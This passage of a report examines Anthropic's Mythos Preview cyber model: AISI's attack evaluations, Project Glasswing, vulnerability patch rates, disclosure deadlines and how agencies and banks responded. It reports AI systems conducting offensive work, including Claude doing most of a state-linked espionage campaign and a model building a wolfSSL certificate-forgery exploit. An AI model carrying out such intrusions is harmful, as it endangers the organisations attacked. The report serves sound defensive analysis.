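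Hashes also cannot show which model found a flaw, which became a point of dispute. FreeBSD's advisories credit "Nicholas Carlini using Claude" without specifying the version, as a user pointed out in the forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*. The flyingpenguin blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) initially questioned whether Mythos Preview had found the NFS flaw. The blogger revised this after Carlini wrote to him to confirm that it had, but kept his other objections. Critics had likewise credited a Linux flaw to Opus 4.6, and *AI misinformation about Anthropic Claude Mythos, Nicholas Carlini and FreeBSD* corrected them by pointing to a patch identifier in Anthropic's post. The identifier cleared up the confusion without putting anyone at risk, since the patch was already published, but readers still had to take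 Anthropic's word for which model had found the flaw.

### What the UK's evaluation added

Stronger evidence came from people outside the company who had used the model. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026. It first gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

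Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model, which means its seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18 steps. A 30% success rate is little comfort to a defender, because an intruder who gets halfway through a network may already have done damage.

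Anthropic's card had described its outside testers' results without saying how many attempts the model needed or how far it got when it failed. Both documents said that the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI added that the tests did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. The result therefore cannot show whether a hospital with staff watching its alerts would have stopped the attack, and AISI said it could not be sure that the model could attack well-defended systems. This gives hospitals a reason to spend money on monitoring as well as patches.

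AISI was also more helpful to utilities. Anthropic had reported the model's failure on operational technology as a limit on how much it had improved, which could have reassured a power company. The model also failed AISI's industrial simulation, "Cooling Tower", but AISI explained that it had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary IT systems, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment.

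Any remaining reassurance lasted about a month, until Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. AISI had observed in April that the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process in each attempt. An organisation should therefore take a reported failure to mean only that the version tested failed within the limit it was given, and should avoid building a long-term plan around that result.

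AISI depended on Anthropic for access to the model, but it chose the tests and had no product to sell. It also ended its evaluation with a short list of recommendations: install security updates regularly, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. It directed readers to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for protection against common online threats. The advice was not new, but a small organisation could start on it without understanding the tests.

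### A real attack without traces to search for

Anthropic had more information to offer outsiders in November 2025, when it reported a real espionage campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It said a group it called GTG-1002, which it attributed to the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations it had identified.

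Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file fingerprints. A bank that had not been notified could read how the campaign proceeded, but it had nothing specific to look for in its logs and had to trust that Anthropic had identified every victim.

Fear of helping other attackers is probably not the reason Anthropic left indicators out of its GTG-1002 report, because a list of network addresses doesn't teach anyone how to carry out an attack. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid disrupting an investigation or exposing a victim. It may also have seen little use in publishing them, since the group relied largely on common hacking tools, whose traces would not have distinguished it from other attackers. Even so, Anthropic could have said which indicators it had and whether it had shared them privately with defenders. The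 Mythos Preview card gave careful measurements and no indicators because there was no attack to trace, but the GTG-1002 report described an attack and still gave outsiders nothing to search for.

### The charge that the reports are promotional

Many critics think such reports serve the developer more than the public. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He found the figures "fishy" because they showed many flaws and almost no patches, and he objected that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, flyingpenguin lists what the Mythos system card's seven pages on cybersecurity left out: a count of zero-days, a list of flaws, a severity breakdown, a disclosure timeline and a false-alarm rate.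 The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* adds that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on just 198 manual reviews.

Anthropic replies that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold a flaw's location, but not to withhold most of the items on flyingpenguin's list. A false-alarm rate or a count of flaws by severity would be almost useless to an attacker. Anthropic now publishes such figures on its dashboard, which suggests it could have included at least preliminary ones in April.

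The objection about the 198 reviews is weaker than it sounds, because a sample of that size can support an estimate for thousands of flaws if it is representative. Human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those reports and came within one level in 98%. The sample was probably not representative, since Anthropic sent the experts the most severe reports first, but Carlini and colleagues made their estimate conditional on this level of agreement continuing. By November it had, with outside firms agreeing exactly on 88.0% of the 1,868 findings they had rated. Anthropic engaged those firms, however, so patches from maintainers are more independent evidence.

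Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighs the public evidence and separates two skills that are often confused in the debate. The first is building exploits, where Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend on an index of about fifteen cyber tests, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI considers this a clear advance. Anthropic gives the same skill as a main reason for restricting the model's release. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

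The evidence is less clear for the second skill, finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

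Schneier's doubts about finding flaws therefore have some support, but his flat denial goes further than the evidence. One of his readers, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier could not know the claim was false without the unreleased data. The denial also does not cover exploits, where the case for Mythos Preview is strongest.

Patching sooner makes sense for a hospital whether or not Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, a claim that critics give good reasons to distrust. In April 2026, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cited AISLE's work as evidence that smaller, cheaper, public models could reproduce many of Anthropic's examples. If so, attackers could already get much of the same ability, and the hospital had less time to prepare than Anthropic's announcement implied.

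### Who translates the reports

A 244-page card suits specialists, who need to know the conditions of each test to judge it. A hospital's IT manager is unlikely to read it, and most organisations learn of a finding from someone else's summary. Journalists write much of this material, as in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and so do professional advisers. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explained AISI's evaluation to the firm's clients and took a middle position between hype and dismissal.

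These summaries tend to leave out the test conditions. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) repeats the commentator Drew Breunig's reading of AISI's results, which is that to secure a system, its owner has to spend more on finding exploits with AI than attackers will spend on using them. That rule rests on tests of networks that nobody was defending. A small clinic that took it literally might conclude that it could not afford to be safe, even though it could do a lot to protect itself by installing updates and removing old accounts.

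Government agencies are better placed to translate findings because they can question the testers and have a duty to the public. In Britain, AISI says it measures what models can do and works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which publish advice for businesses. Glasswing's partners could also help, because they have seen the model work on real systems. Confidentiality agreements initially limited what they could pass on, but according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, Anthropic has changed the terms so they can share key information more widely.

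An organisation without security specialists may get the most help from its suppliers, who know which products it has bought. In *CVE-2026-5747*, its page on the Firecracker flaw, the software company Red Hat tells customers that the flaw affects none of its currently supported products. A customer whose systems all come from Red Hat can then move on to the next flaw.

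## Project Glasswing and the route from a found flaw to a patch

Most organisations cannot repair the software they run, however well they understand a warning. They have to wait for the software's maintainers to write patches. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that some of those maintainers could start work before attackers had a model comparable to Anthropic's.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

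Besides Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, the launch partners in April 2026 were Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Other organisations that build or maintain critical software brought the total to about 50. They use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Anthropic's web page for the programme, *Project Glasswing*, partners pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million received, although Anthropic's credits of up to $100 million can cover this. Anthropic also pledged $4 million to open-source security organisations.

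Anthropic promised to share what it learned so that the whole industry could benefit. In April the security company VulnCheck wrote that Anthropic had indicated it would publish a summary around July. Anthropic published the first results sooner, on 22 May, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an initial update with totals and a few examples. It said it could not describe its partners' findings in full without putting users at risk.

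An Anthropic spokeswoman, quoted in the Wall Street Journal and cited by Tech Brew, said the partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements that at first limited what they could share. Quartz (2026) reports that terms Anthropic introduced in May let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure standards. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been pressing privately for such a change. Sharing is voluntary, however, so a small bank still cannot require a large one to tell it anything.

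On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how it chose them. Each had to meet its security requirements, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from industries that the first group had barely covered, including power, water, healthcare and communications, and many supplied software that other organisations rely on. A week later, Hale (2026) reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* that the telecoms company was the first British firm to join publicly.

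By October Anthropic had merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source*. One level, Specialized Access, lets approved users work with the most advanced models under minimal restrictions. Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that the partners' discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. On the same day it launched the Cyber Mission, which adds one programme for critical infrastructure and another for open-source software.

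OpenAI also gives selected defenders more access than it gives the public, through a trusted-access scheme for security work and a programme called Daybreak. The two companies differed mainly in what everyone else could use. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, whereas OpenAI sold Astra with safeguards, which it planned to relax for more defenders through Daybreak. OpenAI's approach gets a useful tool to many security teams early but relies on the safeguards to stop attackers. Glasswing relied much less on safeguards, but it left most security teams without the model.

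### How a repair spreads

Anthropic argues that working with a small group of partners also helps outsiders, because everyone who uses a partner's software benefits when the partner fixes it. How much work an outsider has to do depends on the kind of software.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Cloudflare's customers don't have to install anything when it repairs its own servers, but when Microsoft repairs Windows, each hospital that uses it has to install the update. A repair to a shared component takes even longer to reach users, because the maker of each product that contains the component first has to add the new version.

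One such component is wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge the certificates devices use to check that a website is genuine. The attacker could then host a fake banking site that looked legitimate. The library's maintainers have patched the flaw, but a device with the old version stays vulnerable until its manufacturer issues an update and its owner installs it.

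The German security firm SRLabs similarly argued that the number of flaws found by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, about 500, was not itself an outcome. Risk falls only after the maintainers of an open-source program accept a report, fix the code and release a new version, and users adopt that version.

There is evidence that partners increased their patching. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing for some time. Organisations outside the programme get safer software but also have more updates to test and install. Other benefits are limited to the partners. At one bank in the programme, Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but this does not protect customers of banks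 outside the programme.

Repairs also take time even when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic says maintainers need two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found. If an outside organisation then takes 63 days to install the patch, the average Edgescan gives, it is protected 77 days after the maintainer hears of the flaw. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day it announced Glasswing, protection would come on 23 June, two weeks after Fable 5 went on sale.

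### Private notice and public deadlines

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer and publishes it after a deadline, by convention 90 days. Reporting privately keeps attackers from learning of the flaw while users have no defence. The deadline pressures a maintainer who might otherwise ignore the flaw, and lets users eventually hear about it even if nobody fixes it. If a patch comes out earlier, the finder usually waits about 45 more days before publishing details, so that users have time to install it.

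Anthropic's May update and its current policy give different time limits because they cover flaws reported at different times. Flaws that Anthropic reports before 1 January 2027 fall under the earlier policy, which has a 90-day limit and a 45-day wait between a patch and the publication of details. The May update follows the same convention. For flaws reported from that date, the current policy, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, sets a limit of 30 days, or 45 days for less serious flaws.

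| | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw without a patch becomes public | after 90 days | after 30 days |
| Less serious flaw without a patch becomes public | after 90 days | after 45 days |
| Full technical details follow a patch | after about 45 days | after about 30 days |

If Anthropic reports one serious flaw on 1 December 2026 and another on 1 January 2027, and the maintainers patch neither, the first can stay private until 1 March but the second becomes public on 31 January. In April, Anthropic gave itself 135 days to reveal the reports behind its hash commitments, which is the sum of the old 90-day and 45-day periods.

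Under the new policy, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish after 7 days, which may be extended by another 7. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator and publishes when the deadline expires. Anthropic also says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

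The shorter deadlines could help or harm outsiders. A hospital that hears of an unpatched flaw after 30 days can switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine from the network, but attackers hear of the flaw on the same day. The change does little harm if maintainers nearly always finish repairs within a month. Anthropic's average repair time of two weeks is only weak evidence that they do, because it covers only repaired flaws, and maintainers had not repaired most of the flaws Anthropic had reported when it gave that figure.

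### From found to fixed

Published counts of Glasswing's results measure different things, but several commentators have treated them as a single series. By 22 May the partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed.

Anthropic had also been scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic's own staff had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were also serious. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to the maintainers of 281 projects, and it knew of patches for 97 of those flaws.

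The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing*, a research note from June 2026, counts those 1,596 flaws among the partners' 10,000 and concludes that maintainers had patched less than 1% of everything found. But the 97 patches came from the open-source work, much of which Anthropic did itself, as SecurityWeek pointed out. Maintainers had patched about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and nobody outside the programme could calculate a patch rate for the partners' findings.

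The May figures also suggest that maintainers dealt with the worst flaws first. They had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported (14%), and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Better reports may explain some of this difference, since most reports of serious flaws had been checked by a person and most of the others had not.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings in September, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 202 were fixed. He calculated that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of the findings. However, the 26,153 are what Anthropic calls candidates, which are all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws the model has produced, before anyone has checked them. Maintainers had not heard of most of them and so could not have fixed them.

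| Date in 2026 | What the total covers | Total | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | serious flaws that partners found | over 10,000 | no figure |
| 22 May | open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 97 |
| 8 September | entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 202 |
| 2 November | entries in the public ledger | 7,349 | 217 |
| 2 November | open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 629 |

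Both November figures for fixed flaws come from Anthropic. The higher one, from its dashboard, counts every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a patch, and the lower one counts ledger entries marked as fixed. Garrity noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard had 421 patches and the ledger 202, and suspected that Anthropic was not reviewing the ledger carefully. Delay may explain part of the mismatch, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches and names the affected project only when the disclosure window closes. Recent patches may therefore not be marked as fixed there yet.

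The number of fixes depends heavily on the source. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and recorded only 15 more fixes. That matches the ledger, but the dashboard shows 208 more patches over roughly the same period. In its own research, VulnCheck also found 442 CVEs (public identifiers for known flaws) that it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

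For an outsider, the most useful measure is the share of flaws reported to maintainers that have been patched, which doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November. That is still low after seven months, and it overstates how many organisations are safe, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

### Firefox

The process of finding and patching flaws worked well at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview and fixed them in a single release, Firefox 150. It had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

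Mozilla avoided most of the delays that hold up other fixes. It was examining its own code, so no outsider had to persuade it to take a report seriously. Its engineers know the browser well enough to tell a dangerous flaw from a harmless one. Firefox also normally updates itself, so a clinic whose staff used it could receive all 271 fixes without doing anything.

Companies that scan their own code have had similar success with a weaker model. Users of Claude Security, a product Anthropic sells to businesses, patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 in its first three weeks. Maintainers had patched 97 open-source flaws by then. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and must go through coordinated disclosure. If that is right, a flaw's chances of repair depend heavily on whether its finder can change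 the code.

In October, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox patches into working attacks before the updates had reached users. Mozilla can repair hundreds of flaws in a release and still leave users exposed if the update takes days or weeks to arrive.

### Where repairs fail to reach outsiders

Many open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle before Glasswing began. The Cloud Security Alliance says curl, a data-transfer tool, closed its public bug bounty because AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that such submissions mainly hit the most popular projects, which have more people to deal with them, and that smaller projects feared they would be next. Anthropic's reports were mostly better, but they added to the same backlog. By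 May, several maintainers had told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

Claude's severity ratings can make it harder for maintainers to decide what to do first, because a volunteer who trusted them would treat nearly every report as urgent. In September Garrity looked at the ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms that Anthropic pays agree with Claude far more often, but maintainers may know better how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

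In March, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers sort and repair reported flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, founded Akrites, which *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes as a shared security response team for critical open-source projects with a single standard process for disclosure. A shared team could be especially useful to small projects because it can supply people who know how to write and release a security fix.

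Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October, gives projects that sign up free scans by Anthropic's strongest models. Maintainers get more reports but have to check them themselves, because no person reviews the results before they arrive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report under Anthropic's usual disclosure rules. Another 11 were real but already known, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used cryptography library, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

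Curl's results were much worse than the trial's. According to VulnCheck, the project had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by November. It had decided that 19 described no vulnerability and 6 described minor ones, and it had yet to assess the other 9. The trial covered only findings that Claude had rated as serious, across many projects, whereas curl is a single program that experts have already searched thoroughly. Professional testers, who can confirm that a bug exists, judged the trial's findings. Curl's reports were judged by its maintainers, who decide whether a bug breaks a guarantee to curl's users. Anthropic warns that the scanner can get a project's security assumptions wrong.

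Anthropic sets no 90-day deadline for scanner findings that nobody has validated. This is reasonable, since many may be wrong and volunteers should not have to rush to deal with false alarms. But if a report of a real flaw sits unread in a maintainer's email, there is no set date by which outsiders such as hospitals will learn of it.

Attackers can learn of a flaw from its patch before a hospital installs the update. Anthropic holds back technical details for 30 or 45 days so that users can update first, but this protects them less now that models can work out the flaw from the patch alone. Open-source software is especially exposed because anyone can read the changes to its code. Some maintainers also release a fix without a security advisory. A hospital that installs urgent updates first might leave such a fix for the next monthly round, while an attacker who uses a model to read every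 code change could recognise it the same day. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

Owners of industrial and medical equipment often cannot move that fast. The Cloud Security Alliance says they update it every few months or years, because regulators may have to certify changes and stopping the equipment is expensive or dangerous. Punto Informatico says known flaws in infrastructure can stay open for many years, because operators cannot switch the systems off and depend on a few suppliers to install patches. A hospital may therefore know about a flaw in its scanner and a patch that fixes it, but not be allowed to install the patch.

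Anthropic's new infrastructure programme works through suppliers of this kind. It gives eleven companies, including Hitachi, Rockwell Automation and the industrial security specialist Dragos, access to its models and sends engineers to help them on site. A supplier that looks after hundreds of power stations can spread a repair more widely than any single operator could, but it still has to wait until each station can stop. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the view that such systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

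Some software has nobody in the programme to repair it. Anthropic looks for flaws in open-source code and in closed-source products whose owners have authorised it to do so. A clinic, however, might run its appointments on a program that a local contractor wrote ten years ago. The contractor is not a partner, the code is not public, and Anthropic has no permission to examine it. If the program contains an open-source library that Anthropic has helped to repair, the clinic benefits only if the contractor is still in business and installs the new version. Such gaps are likely because Anthropic chose partners by looking for code that very large numbers of people depend on. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individual developers would probably need access to the best tools.

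### Why so few flaws have a patch

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day window remained, it had probably missed some patches that maintainers released without an advisory, and its reports were adding to the load on an already overworked community.

The first reason now explains much less of the delay, because 90 days had passed by 20 August for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. In early September the dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if all of them were for flaws reported by 22 May, almost three quarters of those 1,596 reports would still have had no known patch. Some of the reports were false alarms or duplicates, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without a full check, as the maintainers had asked. Even so, waiting for the first deadline clearly does not explain the whole delay.

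By October Anthropic was putting more emphasis on its own limited capacity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. The November dashboard supports this explanation. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws after such a review. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic says many others were real flaws it had lacked the capacity to report.

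This delay puts outsiders at risk, because a flaw stays open while its report is pending. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Someone else had found those flaws first and repaired the code, but an attacker who found them first would have kept them secret.

Garrity thinks the programme has not lived up to its launch and is shifting the work onto the volunteers it promised to help. He also points out that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 CVEs he attributes to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That inference is weak, because coordinated disclosure aims to get flaws fixed before attackers use them, so a successful programme would also produce a low number. Attackers may also have used others without anyone noticing.

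His complaint about the burden on maintainers has better support. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. On 2 November its dashboard listed only 3,225. Anthropic explained that many of its reported findings were duplicates, and that it had stopped counting those and some that it had withdrawn. The maintainers had asked for unfiltered reports, but they could not have known that Anthropic would send them the same flaw more than once.

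## What organisations without early access did with the warning

While Glasswing's partners and the open-source maintainers worked through their reports, everyone else had to act on what Anthropic had published on 7 April. Most heard about it from a national cyber agency, a financial supervisor or an industry body. Some of these bodies responded within days, although several had never used the model.

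### Advice from cyber agencies

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was among the first to respond. By 11 April it expected Mythos Preview to have significant consequences for the cyber threat, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026), a dpa news report. The office's president, Claudia Plattner, said her staff had not yet been able to test the model and had learned how it worked by talking to its developers. New Zealand's NCSC also relied on Anthropic for information. Its guidance of 23 April, *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, cited Anthropic for the claim that the model could build working exploits, and advised organisations to check that they could detect and contain an intruder.

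Britain had its own evidence, because AISI had tested the model. Kendall and Jarvis (2026) cited both Anthropic's announcement and AISI's results in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April. The two ministers also cited AISI's estimate that the best models' abilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk, rehearse their response to an attack, get certified under Cyber Essentials, and sign up for Early Warning, a free service that alerts organisations to possible attacks on them. Small organisations with the certificate can also get free cyber insurance. A clinic could do all of this without understanding AI, and the ministers acknowledged that they were recommending the same measures they would for traditional threats.

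A week later Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged organisations to act with "10 times urgency", as Manthorpe reported in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026). But Horne did not yet consider AI a national security threat, because the new models were exposing more flaws rather than creating new kinds of attack.

The NCSC's "patch wave" advice of 1 May was more specific. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that the agency wants organisations to start with systems that anyone on the internet can reach, then move inwards. It also wants them to switch on automatic updates that do not interrupt service, and to replace old systems that no longer receive updates. The NCSC based this on a general judgement that the industry had put off repairs for years and that AI would now expose the backlog, so the advice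 still applies even if Anthropic exaggerated what its model could do.

According to Steelwise's critical blog post *The NCSC says brace for a patch wave*, NHS England instead ordered its staff in the same week to make nearly all its public source code private by 11 May, because AI could find flaws in it. Hiding code makes flaws harder for attackers to find, but it doesn't fix them, and it also shuts out people who might have reported them. The move may also do little to hinder the newest models, since Mythos Preview built exploits for Windows without the source code.

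In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was slower. It declined to comment on Mythos in mid-April, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). The Trump administration had cut the agency's funding and staff, and its nominee to run the agency had been waiting more than a year for Senate approval.

On 10 June CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws first and let them defer the rest. An agency has three days to fix a flaw if attackers can reach the system, are already exploiting the flaw, can automate the attack and would gain full control (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). In certain cases the agency must also check whether anyone had broken in before it installed the patch. CISA gave AI as a reason for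 the urgency but did not mention a particular model or finding in its announcement.

Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the new limits. That deadline falls eight months after the Mythos announcement. CISA cannot impose the limits on hospitals or private utilities, though its acting director "strongly encourages" others to do the same, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Matthew Hartman of the consultancy Merlin Group told CPO Magazine that it may be some time before many organisations can repair flaws within days.

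### Advice from industry bodies

Many industries have centres that pass security information to their members. The water industry's centre, WaterISAC, issued an advisory on 16 April, *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), which repeated Anthropic's claim of thousands of zero-days and described the model as changing the speed and scale of existing threats, not as a new class of attack. The same day, O'Shea's *Advice on Anthropic's Mythos Preview cybersecurity model* (2026) gave health organisations an official warning that the coming disclosures could strain organisations with old or unsupported software. The Center for Internet Security's *Mythos AI* also told security managers to expect more flaws of familiar kinds.

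If these bodies are right, an organisation can keep its existing security plan and carry it out faster. This suits organisations that have a plan and the staff to follow it, but those that had already failed to install updates for lack of money received the same advice again, more urgently.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gave more detailed instructions in June. In its note on Glasswing, which drew on Anthropic's May figures, it told companies to check which of the 281 open-source projects with reported flaws they depended on, and to install the 97 known patches as emergency changes. It told operators that could not patch to separate the equipment from the rest of the network, limit what each account can do and keep logs.

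Two of the alliance's instructions are hard to follow. One requires the full list of 281 affected projects, which an outsider could not have obtained because Anthropic does not name a project until the disclosure window closes. The other advises security teams to arrange private channels with maintainers so that they hear about flaws before the public does. One company might benefit from this, but if thousands tried it, volunteers who were already struggling to read their bug reports would also have to answer the companies. Telling more people about an unpatched flaw also makes it more likely that an attacker will hear about it.

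Large companies also had a briefing to work with, which Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink* describes as having 13 risks, 11 priority actions, ten questions for security chiefs and a section ready to show to a board. A bank can assign someone to each action, but a hospital with one IT manager would do better to start with the three steps in the British ministers' letter.

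### Banks and their supervisors

Financial authorities reacted early because many banks use the same software, so a single flaw could affect several at once. German banks discussed Mythos with the authorities, and the financial regulator BaFin told firms to be ready to fix newly discovered flaws quickly, according to The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026), a Reuters report of 16 April. BaFin's statement did not specify which systems to check first. Five days later, the president of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, called the model a "double-edged sword" in a speech, according to Reuters' *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns* (2026).

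The FCA, which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on 15 May. They judged that current AI models already had greater cyber ability than a skilled practitioner, but did not name a model or a test. They said firms should be able to rank and fix many flaws at once, know which open-source components they use, and consider unsupported systems when deciding what to spend. They added in a footnote that the statement was not meant to create new expectations, so a firm that ignored it faced no additional risk of regulatory action.

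Supervisors also had a source of information that most banks lacked. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed, at the request of the Bank of England's governor, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. Later official warnings may therefore draw on unpublished information, but a bank reading them cannot tell to what extent.

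The European Central Bank (ECB) went furthest. It called in banks in late May, then wrote on 7 July to the chief executives of the 110 banks it supervises directly. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), pointed to models that find flaws and build exploits at "unprecedented speed". *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (Katanich, 2026) reports that each bank had until 31 October to submit a plan for faster patching, better detection and closer checks on suppliers. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February 2027. Also on 7 July, the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, published a warning about such models. It had raised its assessment of cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June.

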